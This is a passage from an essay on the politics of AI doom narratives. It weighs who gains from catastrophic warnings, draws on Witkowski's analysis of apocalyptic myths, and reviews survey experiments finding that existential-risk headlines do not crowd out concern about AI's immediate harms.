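Whatever its merits, such a law would specify who must do what, so a journalist could later check whether a company had waited. Two months might be far too short, but people can argue for a longer delay, whereas there is little to negotiate with someone who says that AI will escape sooner or later. Ordinary readers would not help carry out the law directly, but they could ask their representatives whether they support it.

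### Who gains from talk of doom

A sceptic may suspect that large AI companies would welcome such a law, and the talk of catastrophe behind it, out of self-interest. The suspicion has some basis. A large company can afford evaluators and paperwork that would put a small competitor out of business, and a company that warns its product might end the world is also claiming that the product is powerful.

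Witkowski raises a more general version of this suspicion by asking who benefits when people imagine the end of the world in one way rather than another. AI appears in his essay only as a stock villain of popular culture, so applying his argument to the public debate about AI is an inference. His main examples are political. Far-right proponents of the myth of a "Great Replacement" of white Europeans use the fear of extinction to justify rigid hierarchies. The Islamic State looked forward to a final battle at Dabiq, a small town in Syria. It hoped terrorist attacks would turn Westerners against their Muslim neighbours and force those Muslims to choose a side, bringing the battle closer. White terrorists copied the strategy, and Witkowski thinks the two sides together are turning their prophecy into a self-fulfilling one.

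His treatment of climate change is closer to the AI debate. He argues that anxious middle-class people sort their rubbish and replace the bath with a shower to feel some control over what is coming. Expecting the end makes it easier for them to accept living worse than their parents and keeps them feeling guilty, while the economic system carries on much as before. He fears that politicians will eventually say the world is beyond saving but Poland can be saved if it closes its borders. A government could easily make a similar argument about AI, saying that superintelligence is coming anyway and so its own country must build it first, whatever the consequences.

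Witkowski admits that his sketch is not strictly scientific, and it has an obvious gap. A warning can serve somebody's interests whether it is true or false, so its usefulness doesn't show whether it is true. This applies both to the Great Replacement, which is a racist fantasy, and to the warming of the climate, which thermometers record. Calm can serve people's interests too. In Growiec's story, the managers have shareholders and a government to please, and every incentive to believe that the model is safe.

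A related complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination by biased systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three preregistered online survey experiments, they showed 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried considerably more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

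That is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that one worry pushes out another in a reader's mind, but weaker evidence about politics. A survey respondent can easily worry about two things, whereas a parliament has a limited number of sitting days and a newspaper has one front page. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of coverage. The experiments don't show what happens to legislation on biased software when ministers spend their time on superintelligence, and they weren't designed to find out who profits from the talk.

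Sceptics also point out that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This is a reasonable ground for distrusting a prophet who offers only conviction, but it is weaker evidence about extinction than it seems, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction. Any species that can review its own forecasts of extinction will find that they all failed, whether it has been safe all along or very lucky. A track record is more informative about smaller claims made along the way, such as when a certain ability will appear or whether a safety test will catch a deceptive model, since people survive to see how those turn out.
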